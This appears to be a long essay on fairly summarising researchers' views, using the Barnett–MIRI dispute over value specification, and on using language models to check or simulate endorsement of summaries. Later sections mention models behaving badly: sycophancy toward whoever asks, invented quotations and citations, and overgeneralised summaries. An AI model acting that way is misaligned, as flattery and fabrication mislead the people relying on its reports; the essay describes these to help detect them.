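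Both sides can cite Bensinger's essay. The AI it describes understands people perfectly but doesn't care what they meant, which fits MIRI's account of the difficulty. As Barnett pointed out, though, the AI does care about the goal it was given, and the disaster happens because the programmers specified that goal badly.

### What the three researchers answered

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans will approve of. He added that anyone who had concluded otherwise by "clever textual close reading" had reached a contradiction and needed to start again.

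He explained that the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings but is impossible for other reasons. He wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the old texts might mislead people because nobody at MIRI had expected a system like GPT-4, so they hadn't worded their explanations to prevent this misunderstanding. He wished he had all the old conversations in one place so he could search them for evidence.

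Soares went back to his paper's abstract, where he had written that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He thought this supported his memory of his argument. He also recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. A reader replied that GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so Soares might have changed his mind by then.

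Bensinger cited MIRI's first technical agenda, from 2014, in which he said MIRI had made a point of explaining that the problem wasn't AI being bad at language. He added that the cauldron was a toy problem. It showed that nobody could write down a simple formal description of a system that fills a bucket without serious side effects, and it wasn't a forecast of when real machines would fill one. He was inclined to prefer a different example after seeing how much this one confused people. He acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language abilities so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

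Barnett complained in turn that all three had answered a claim he had explicitly rejected. He pointed to his own text, which supports him. He guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" who stood for many earlier critics.

Lauro Langosco, another commenter, thought the misreading was understandable. He read Barnett as saying that MIRI had doubted AI would both understand human values and answer honestly about them, which is close to the claim Barnett rejected. A year later, Barnett still stood by his argument but said he had been careless with his language and that people had misread him in a predictable direction.

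An onlooker made more progress by restating both positions. The onlooker guessed that Barnett meant roughly that MIRI expected an AI to have the information about human values somewhere but thought a usable, explicit version would be hard to get, and that GPT-4 provides one. Yudkowsky, the onlooker guessed, would answer that even a usable version doesn't make an AI care about those values. Barnett called this "a reasonably accurate summary" of the discussion, especially of his own part. Soares also tried several restatements of Barnett's argument, and Barnett told him which came closest.

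After Barnett clarified his claim, Bensinger replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever seen a usable function for rating outcomes as an important part of the problem. Barnett responded with a passage from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published explanations of alignment. The writer, whom Barnett assumed to be Yudkowsky, imagined a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to us. The writer thought this would probably solve the whole problem.

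That passage is good evidence that its writer thought such a function was important. But the writer wanted human value "in all its glory", whereas Barnett was talking about judgments as good as an average person's. Bensinger could accept the passage and still deny that GPT-4 provides what it describes.

### Yudkowsky's note on his essay

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome happens. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photo of your mother and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

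In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He called this obviously false. He pointed out that the central example isn't literally about an AI, and that he would have used an AI if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. His point was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, the length of the shortest complete description of them. That matters for AI because it affects how much developers have to get a superintelligence to want.

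The essay supports what he says about understanding. The pump isn't intelligent, so it can't misunderstand anyone, and the disaster comes from what you asked for. It is part of the set-up that the pump can't take requests in English.

Yudkowsky's remark that the example isn't about AI is less persuasive as a reply to his critics. He classed the pump as a genie for which no wish is safe, then discussed more intelligent genies. One reader replied that the only genie of this sort he expected to meet in real life was an AI.

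The note doesn't settle the argument with Barnett, because it rejects a claim that Barnett had also rejected. In a later comment under the essay, Yudkowsky came closer to addressing Barnett's question. He wrote that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but that those approaches would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything. Barnett answered that he had only claimed that specification looked easier than Yudkowsky had portrayed it, and that the difficulty of aiming an AI didn't rebut this.

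### What the texts settle

The old texts show that MIRI didn't expect a superintelligence to misunderstand what people want. Soares's abstract and the 2017 agenda are particularly good evidence because both date from before GPT-4, when nobody at MIRI had a failed prediction to explain away.

A rough calculation shows why the date matters. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that an author once held some view. An author who never held it would deny it 90% of the time, and one who held it but has forgotten or is embarrassed would deny it 60% of the time. A denial then lowers the chance only to 40%. Suppose the critic instead finds an old passage that conflicts with the view. If someone who held the view had a 5% chance of writing the passage, and someone who didn't had a 50% chance, finding it lowers the chance from 50% to about 9%.

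In the texts, MIRI's researchers also described specification as difficult. Soares's phrase "no easy task" refers to getting preferences out of a model of a human, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that MIRI was always talking about the AI's own preferences. In the discussion with Barnett, Soares agreed that choosing what an AI should aim at is a real problem, though he thought most of the difficulty lay in aiming it at anything at all. He said he had usually talked about how fragile human values are because most audiences need to hear that first.

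This is a good explanation of why a reader might overestimate how much specification worried MIRI. How much space a speaker gives a problem depends partly on what the audience already knows, so Barnett's passages can show that MIRI considered specification hard, but not how much of the total difficulty it accounted for.

The texts leave open how good a specification would have to be. Vaniver thought MIRI had always required something much better than ordinary moral judgment. He cited coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Barnett read that proposal as an ideal, not a minimum requirement. He quoted another post, in which Yudkowsky explained that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that current techniques aren't on course to produce even an AI that isn't roughly certain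 to kill everyone. Yudkowsky wasn't talking about giving an AI exact human values. Another commenter noticed that people were defending the higher standard with examples like the burning building, where ordinary judgment would be good enough.

The texts also can't show what Yudkowsky would have said in 2007 about a system like GPT-4. As one critic pointed out, everyone agreed that he expected a superintelligence to understand people, and the dispute was about the systems that come before it. Yudkowsky guaranteed that he would have called a superintelligence very good at predicting human text, but that doesn't address the earlier systems. Bensinger was fairly sure that the Yudkowsky of 2008 wouldn't have seen early progress in language as solving a major part of alignment. He may be right, but he was answering for someone else, and nobody had asked the question at the time.

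Sometimes a passage seems to show what a researcher believed only because the rest of it is missing. In 2010, a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." During the 2023 argument, Barnett cited this as some support for the claim that Yudkowsky had seen AI's poor grasp of human concepts as a major part of the problem.

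Another reader then supplied more of the 2010 comment. Its writer noted that computers took only a few decades to go from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters, and doubted that going from English to control of the Earth would take as long. So Yudkowsky had agreed with a forecast about the speed of AI progress. The exchange still supports a different guess in Barnett's post, that MIRI expected AI to understand language only shortly before AGI, too late for that ability to help with alignment.

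### Whether the author decides what a text means

One reader who reviewed Barnett's post refused to read the 2007 essay as Yudkowsky now wanted, and cited "Death of the Author", a 1967 essay in which the critic Roland Barthes argued that a text's meaning comes from its readers. In 1946, William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had argued that critics shouldn't judge a poem by what the poet intended. E. D. Hirsch replied to such views in 1967 that a text means what its author meant, since otherwise nobody could call an interpretation wrong. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson later defended a middle position, that a literary work means what a well-informed reader would most reasonably think its author intended. A summary that begins "Yudkowsky believed" is a claim about a person, so his intention matters more here than it might for a poem. Even if Hirsch is right, though, the intention that counts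 is the one Yudkowsky had in 2007, and his 2024 note is only evidence of it.

### Quoting first and inferring separately

A summariser can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the words apart from the conclusion drawn from them:

1. Quote the passage and date it, with enough context to show what question the author was answering.
2. State your inference in a separate sentence and mark it as yours.
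3. Ask the author whether they reject the quotation, the inference or neither. Give them the option of saying that they held the view then but have since changed their mind.
4. Ask people who read the passage when it was new what they took it to mean, preferably before telling them about the dispute.

Yudkowsky made a similar request in a note at the top of his published debate with Ngo. He asked people not to write "Eliezer's main scenario for this is" and suggested "In a conversation in September of 2021, Eliezer sketched a hypothetical where" instead, because that reports what the writer observed. The first wording infers his state of mind, and he said such inferences are often wrong.

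In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope used a similar layout to criticise arguments Yudkowsky had made on a podcast, usually quoting Yudkowsky before replying. In one quotation, Yudkowsky says it is difficult to get an AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope objected that nobody could raise a human whose values revolved around duplicating a strawberry "and nothing else". Yudkowsky didn't ask for that in the quoted passage. Pope may have had good reasons for thinking that Yudkowsky's argument required it, but because he printed the quotation, readers can see that "nothing else" is Pope's inference.

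The same quotation is relevant to the Barnett dispute. Yudkowsky introduced the strawberry example by saying he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with our basic notions of morality. So he already thought the difficulty lay elsewhere months before Barnett's post, though this doesn't show what he thought in 2007.

The procedure can be tried on the sentence from 2007 about a finite description of "all the judgments you would make". People in the dispute have connected at least four claims with it:

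- *A superintelligence couldn't learn these judgments.* Yudkowsky rejects this in his note, and Barnett rejects it too.
- *A safe AI needs something equally complicated in its goals.* Yudkowsky accepts this, and says it is why the essay matters for AI.
- *Getting a usable description of the judgments is a hard and important part of alignment.* Barnett thinks MIRI used to believe this. Bensinger denies it, and Yudkowsky doesn't address it in his note.
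- *A description as good as an ordinary person's judgment would be enough.* Barnett reads the essay this way. Soares thinks that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person doesn't identify what is safe for a powerful AI to pursue.

If a critic asked Yudkowsky only whether he used to think AI would struggle with human values, he could truthfully say no while thinking of the first claim. A better question would be, "In 2007, would you have counted a program that rates everyday outcomes as well as a typical adult as major progress on the problem in this essay?" He could answer yes, no, or "yes, but I would have been wrong". The last answer would let him give up the view without denying that he ever held it.

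There is also some evidence of how other people understood MIRI. In September 2023, a week before Barnett's post, an animated version of the essay came out as the introduction to a series on outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective. So Barnett wasn't alone in connecting the essay with specification. Yudkowsky had approved small changes to the text, but this doesn't mean he approved the "outer alignment" label.

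Years before GPT-4, Shah commented on the argument that an AI with a slightly wrong goal will work against people to achieve it. He wrote that if he met someone new from MIRI, he would be unsure whether this argument was their main reason for worrying about AI, but he would assume it was for someone outside MIRI who shared its outlook. If Shah judged both groups correctly, many of MIRI's readers had come away more worried about specification than some of its researchers were. In that case, Barnett could be right about what the texts conveyed even if Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger were right about what they had believed.

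If the author and the summariser still disagree, the summary can include both accounts: "In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that a finite but large description would cover all your judgments. Barnett infers that Yudkowsky thought such a description would be hard to obtain. Yudkowsky says his point was about how much an AI would have to want."

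## Using language models to predict whether a person would agree

Yudkowsky has explained what he meant by some of his old writing, but no researcher has time to review every summary of their work. A language model takes seconds to predict whether a researcher would agree with a sentence, so a summariser can get a prediction for each sentence of a draft and new ones after every revision.

A summariser can use a language model to check a summary in two ways. One is to give the model the source and ask whether the summary fits it, which tests fidelity to the text. The other is to ask the model to answer as the person summarised would if asked whether they accept the summary. This second answer predicts whether the person would endorse the summary, and only that person can confirm the prediction.

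### The AI checks in the 2025 exchange

Shlegeris knew MacAskill, so their conversations might have influenced how he read the review. In the chat that Bensinger posted (where the speakers appear as Buck and Rob), Shlegeris said he had also asked some AI models, and that they had called Bensinger's summary inaccurate and unfair based on the review alone. Claude's impression basically matched his own, which suggested to him that he wasn't just relying on private knowledge. He recommended that Bensinger try this kind of check in future.

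MacAskill later rejected Bensinger's main attributions, so his view matched the models' verdict. But this is only one case, and Shlegeris's messages don't include his prompts or the models' full answers. Shlegeris already had a low opinion of the summary, and his wording may have shown it. Claude had also almost certainly learned something about MacAskill from its training data, so it is hard to guarantee that its answer was "based just on his review". Replacing the names with letters would help a little, though a model might still recognise a well-known author.

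The models' judgment also can't show what most readers took from the review, because a model processes every line, unlike someone skimming X.

MacAskill instead had a model write the summary. In his reply to Bensinger, he wanted to describe *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without letting his own biases in, so he gave GPT-5 Pro a PDF of the book and published its summary as his understanding of the book's argument. According to this summary, building superhuman AI would be "predictably fatal", and governments should immediately enforce a worldwide halt by controlling computing power through a treaty, banning research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, neutralising rogue data centres.

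He also printed GPT-5 Pro's description of what readers would think the book was about. It was blunter, with a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto and governments prepared to bomb data centres. Testing this description would require asking readers, because it is a prediction about them, whereas the first summary can be compared with the book.

Neither shows whether Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the account, and they don't seem to have said publicly whether they would. Commenters who answered MacAskill mostly argued with his strategy. In one commenter's summary of the book, people are plummeting towards AGI, stopping will take something big and hard, and so they should do it. This fits GPT-5 Pro's first summary well enough, but the commenter emphasises the reasoning more than the measures.

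According to Shlegeris, the book's central claim is that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone if it comes from current trends in AI progress. GPT-5 Pro's summary leaves out that condition, and the authors might well ask for it to be added. Someone who holds the conditional claim can also believe that people might one day build a safe superintelligence by other methods. MacAskill kept his own bias out of the wording, but the summary may contain a mistake that he wouldn't have made himself.

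### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

A verdict on a whole summary, like the one Shlegeris got, doesn't show which sentences are at fault. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of 1,800 summaries that three language models wrote of clinical trials, used a more precise check:

1. Take the official record of the trial as the premise.
2. Take each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis, ignoring fragments shorter than ten characters.
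3. Have a small model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, estimate the probability that the premise supports the hypothesis.
4. Divide the number of sentences with a probability above 0.5 by the number of sentences scored.

If eight sentences out of ten pass, the summary scores 0.8. A sentence that contradicts the record lowers the score as much as one that only goes beyond it, so *Faithful by Design* also reports an average probability of contradiction.

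A summariser could run the same check on a summary of a researcher's views, using the researcher's post in place of the trial record. The check would probably catch many claims that the researcher never made. It would be less reliable on the phrase "main argument" in Shah's draft, because Yudkowsky did make the argument, and the log doesn't show how much of his view depends on it.

To catch omissions, the summariser can reverse the check and test whether each point on the researcher's own list of important points follows from the summary.

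### What goes wrong when models write the summary

Many people now get their account of a paper from a chatbot. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader than the original. All three can also distort a summary of someone's opinions, as these invented examples show:

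| Change | In a summary of a study | In a summary of a person's views |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a quantity | "Three quarters of the patients improved" becomes "Patients improve" | "Several people I asked doubt this" becomes "Researchers doubt this" |
| Moving from past to present | "The drug reduced pain" becomes "The drug reduces pain" | "Lind wrote in 2023 that" becomes "Lind believes that" |
| Turning a description into advice | "Patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "Doctors should recommend this therapy" | "She expects companies to use AI for safety research" becomes "She wants companies to use AI for safety research" |

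People make these mistakes too. Bensinger made the last one when he treated MacAskill's description of how alignment might go as a proposal to race ahead.

In one test, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 of which contained a broad generalisation of this kind. Sixty-five of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of these abstracts contained one, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts.

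The models differed a lot. Summaries by the three versions of Claude in the study didn't overgeneralise significantly more than the abstracts did, while Llama 3.3 did among the worst. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether conclusions went beyond the original, not whether they were true. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, and companies have since replaced all of those models, so the rates are probably out of date, but the three changes are still worth looking for.

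Few studies have asked authors to grade machine summaries of their own papers. In one, described by the European Society of Cardiology (2025), Philip Moons and his colleagues used Google's NotebookLM to turn ten nursing papers into podcasts with artificial hosts. The papers' authors evaluated the podcasts without being told that AI had made them. Most authors called the podcasts reliable, and half said they would be surprised to learn that a machine had produced them. Authors also reported some inaccuracies, misrepresentations, missing context, and hyped language such as "groundbreaking". Because Moons edits the journal that had published all ten papers, the authors had a reason to be polite in their evaluations.

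Authors were much angrier in December 2025, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, added AI summaries to its digital library and showed them by default in place of the authors' abstracts. One person who checked several said they all contained subtle inaccuracies. The ACM soon put the abstracts first again. In *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, Nelson (2026) discusses the episode as a member of the library's board. He thinks people judge summaries of their own work most harshly because they know it best, but welcome summaries of fields they don't know.

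Nelson also suspects that authors who know a machine wrote a summary will criticise its phrasing even if they find no real errors. That might explain part of the difference from the podcast study, where the authors didn't know. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and people with no complaint about a summary rarely post about it. A summariser who wants an author's honest view of a machine-made draft could mix it with human drafts and ask the author to correct them all before revealing which is which.

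Authors are sometimes right to be annoyed by a summary. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that Elsevier placed AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract of a paper by Madison Williams-Hoffman without telling her. Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, studied radioactive particles left by British atomic tests in Australia. According to this text, her paper relied on three measurements, but it had 51. She told Times Higher Education that she would toss a paper in her field that had analysed only three samples. The system had apparently confused her study with earlier work that she cited.

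A similar mix-up could easily happen with a forum post in which a researcher quotes an opponent at length in order to disagree. A careless check against the text would pass the opponent's claim as the researcher's view because the claim appears in the post.

Other comparisons have favoured AI systems. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, a blinded trial, assessors rated the model's summaries of medical evidence above the human ones for information, readability and level of detail. Assessors who disliked the model's level of detail mostly found it too superficial. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that experts preferred literature reviews by OpenScholar, a specialised system, to those by doctoral students and postdocs.

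These results don't contradict the authors' complaints, because the judges and the authors were assessing different things. Eleven of the 13 assessors in the Cochrane trial were laypeople, who can judge whether a text is clear and informative but are unlikely to notice a shift in the researcher's emphasis. A clear summary with the wrong emphasis may even do more harm than a muddled one, because more people will finish it.

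### A model that answered as Dennett

Shlegeris and MacAskill used models to read and describe texts. Predicting endorsement requires a model to answer as a particular person would. The best-known experiment with a philosopher is described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model released in 2020, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, who adapted Rapoport's rules for criticism. They did this with his permission.

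They asked Dennett ten questions, including whether people have free will and whether dogs feel pain. Then they put the same questions to the model and kept the first four answers to each that met simple criteria, such as being about as long as Dennett's own, rather than choosing the best ones. Participants saw the five answers side by side and tried to pick Dennett's, so someone who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

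| Participants | Number | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
| People recruited online | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% |

The experimenters had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. No expert got all ten questions right, and on two questions the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Their score of 51% is what you would expect if they recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessed among the five options the rest of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). For the people recruited online, the same calculation gives a recognition rate of 5%.

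A model's answer can fool experts and still misrepresent Dennett's view. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* prints Dennett's answer and a model's answer to the question the experts found hardest, whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett said that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. The model's answer was that some robots already have beliefs, and it mentioned robots that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT was "now" building. Dennett had worked with that group in the 1990s. A summariser who relied on the model would have reported the opposite of what Dennett said and supported it with a 30-year-old example.

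Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", though a few were nonsense or plainly got his views wrong. A few of the best said "something I would sign on to without further ado". His remarks are closer to an endorsement test than the quiz is, because he was judging whether the answers stated his views. If he had marked each of the 40 answers as acceptable or not before he died in 2024, the experimenters could have checked whether the ones that fooled experts were also the ones he accepted.

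### What newer models do

Language models have become much better since then, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model and a living philosopher. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, still used the Dennett result as its example of a model imitating an individual philosopher.

Newer experiments have tested imitations of other people. In *IMPersona* (2025), people chatted by text with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person, then guessed which it was. Models trained on the person's messages and given a store of memories passed as human in up to 44% of conversations, compared with at most 25% for models that were only prompted.

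In one failed attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied its target's abbreviations and texting habits, and mentioned a Christmas party that the person had missed. The judge still identified it as AI because there was "way too much enthusiasm". A similar error in a summary would be harder to notice. If a model reported a cautious researcher's arguments accurately but made her sound excited about them, checking each claim against the text might not reveal the error.

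*Beyond Profile* (2025) simulates Lu Xun, a Chinese writer who died in 1936, and scores the simulation's answers against his original text separately for style and content. Answers lose style points for modern vocabulary or a preachy tone. The content score covers only what the answer says, including the facts and whether it is consistent with his ideas, emotions and stances. Someone checking a summary needs the content score, and can ignore the style score unless the summary is written as if in the researcher's own voice.

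Imitation tests may also become less informative as developers train models to pass them. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people read the posting histories of ten Reddit users and guessed which of two replies each user had written. During training, an AI judge made the same comparison, and the developers rewarded the model when the judge couldn't tell its imitation from the user's own reply. A model can earn that reward by learning how someone writes, without learning which claims they would reject.

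### Why a person's own consistency sets the ceiling

A researcher may accept a sentence one day and reject it two weeks later. A model that correctly predicted her first answer would then look wrong when scored against her second. Any report of the model's accuracy should therefore also include how often she gives the same answer when asked again.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected both figures for 1,052 American adults. Each person spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours and answered survey questions about subjects such as politics, religion and family. Participants took the survey again two weeks later, and 79.5% of their answers matched their first ones. In a later revision of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one person at a time and had it answer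 the survey as that person.

With both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, the model matched 72.8% of the answers. Normalising means dividing this by the person's own consistency:

normalised score = 72.8% ÷ 79.5% ≈ 92%

The 92% doesn't mean the model got 92% of the answers right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of people's personalities, gives the same warning about the 85% that an earlier version of the study became known for.

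A normalised score can also make a poor predictor look good. Someone who ignored the individual and always gave the most common answer in the sample would have been right 59.3% of the time, for a normalised score of 75%. A fairer measure starts from that baseline and asks how much of the distance to the person's own consistency the model covered:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

| What the model had | Answers matched | Normalised | Distance covered |
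|---|---|---|---|
| No model, only the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

The rate at which people repeat their own answers is a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy, but a model could exceed it. Suppose a question has two answers and a person gives the first one 88% of the time, more or less at random. Two of their answers would match about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), while a model that always predicted the first answer would be right 88% of the time. No model in the study came close to exceeding the ceiling.

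A model's accuracy depends on the kind of information it has about a person. With only a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, the model matched 59.7% of their answers, no better than guessing the most common answer. With a full interview, it matched 69.4%. Accuracy fell only to 68.7% when the researchers replaced the interview with a bullet-point summary that removed the person's way of speaking, and to 67.1% when they cut 80% of the transcript. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on what people said, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a researcher's views from a few long posts. Telling a model to "answer as a MIRI researcher" gives it little more information than the short paragraph did.

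Interviews didn't improve predictions of how people would behave in games with real money. Public endorsement is also partly behaviour. A researcher may privately consider a summary fair but decline to say so because it would annoy her colleagues. A model that predicted her opinion correctly would then be wrong about her response. *Identity from the Outside* adds that agreement on a questionnaire doesn't show whether an imitation would convince people who know the person well, or how it would hold up over time.

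Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figures for AI researchers and summaries of their views. Shah's emails could supply a small test. A model would get the debate and his draft, without the replies, and predict which of the 24 attributed sentences Yudkowsky and Ngo objected to. Predicting no objections would be right for 16 of the sentences (67%), so it is more useful to count how many of the eight objections the model correctly predicts and how many it predicts wrongly. The emails have been online since 2021, so a current model may have been trained on the answers. Summarisers could build a better test by keeping their own drafts and the corrections private.

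### Where the predictions go wrong

A model learns mostly from old text. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), which considers models that answer on behalf of groups such as physicists, describes their outputs as reflecting the views in their training data. Those answers can therefore be out of date after a group changes its mind. Predictions about one person can have the same problem, and it is worse if the person wrote a lot about an old view and only a paragraph giving it up. Letting the model search for new writing reduces the problem. Asking it for the date of the latest passage supporting each prediction also helps.

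No search will find reasons that a person hasn't published. Wentworth told his reviewers privately that a proof he had mentioned in 2022 was wrong. A model given everything he had posted could not have known this and might have confidently predicted that he still believed the proof. In the survey study, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For roughly half the questions, they contained neither. A summariser should let the model answer "can't tell from the sources" and send the summary sentences that get this answer to the researcher first.

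Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which AI researchers call sycophancy. If Bensinger had told a model that he had written a careful account of MacAskill's review and asked whether it was fair, he might have got a more favorable verdict than Shlegeris did. A user can check for this by asking twice in fresh conversations, once as the summary's author and once as its critic. If the verdict changes with the role, it is very weak evidence about the summary. A better approach is to give the model two rival summaries in random order, without saying who wrote them, and ask which passages in the source count against each one.

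The most dangerous failure is an invented quotation, because readers treat a quotation as the strongest evidence of what someone said. Models also invent references. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a Canadian startup, found hundreds of made-up citations in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper got past three or more reviewers. Searching the source for the exact words takes seconds and catches every invented quotation, provided that someone checks each one and reads the lines around it.

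A model that answers as a researcher is designed to produce sentences that could be mistaken for the researcher's own. Strasser and her colleagues agreed not to publish any text from their Dennett model without his consent, and didn't let outsiders use the model directly. A summariser who asks a model to play Yudkowsky should keep the replies out of the summary and use them only to decide what to ask him. If a reply appears in print, the summariser should state in the same sentence that a machine wrote it, since people who copy a striking line often leave out the explanation above it.
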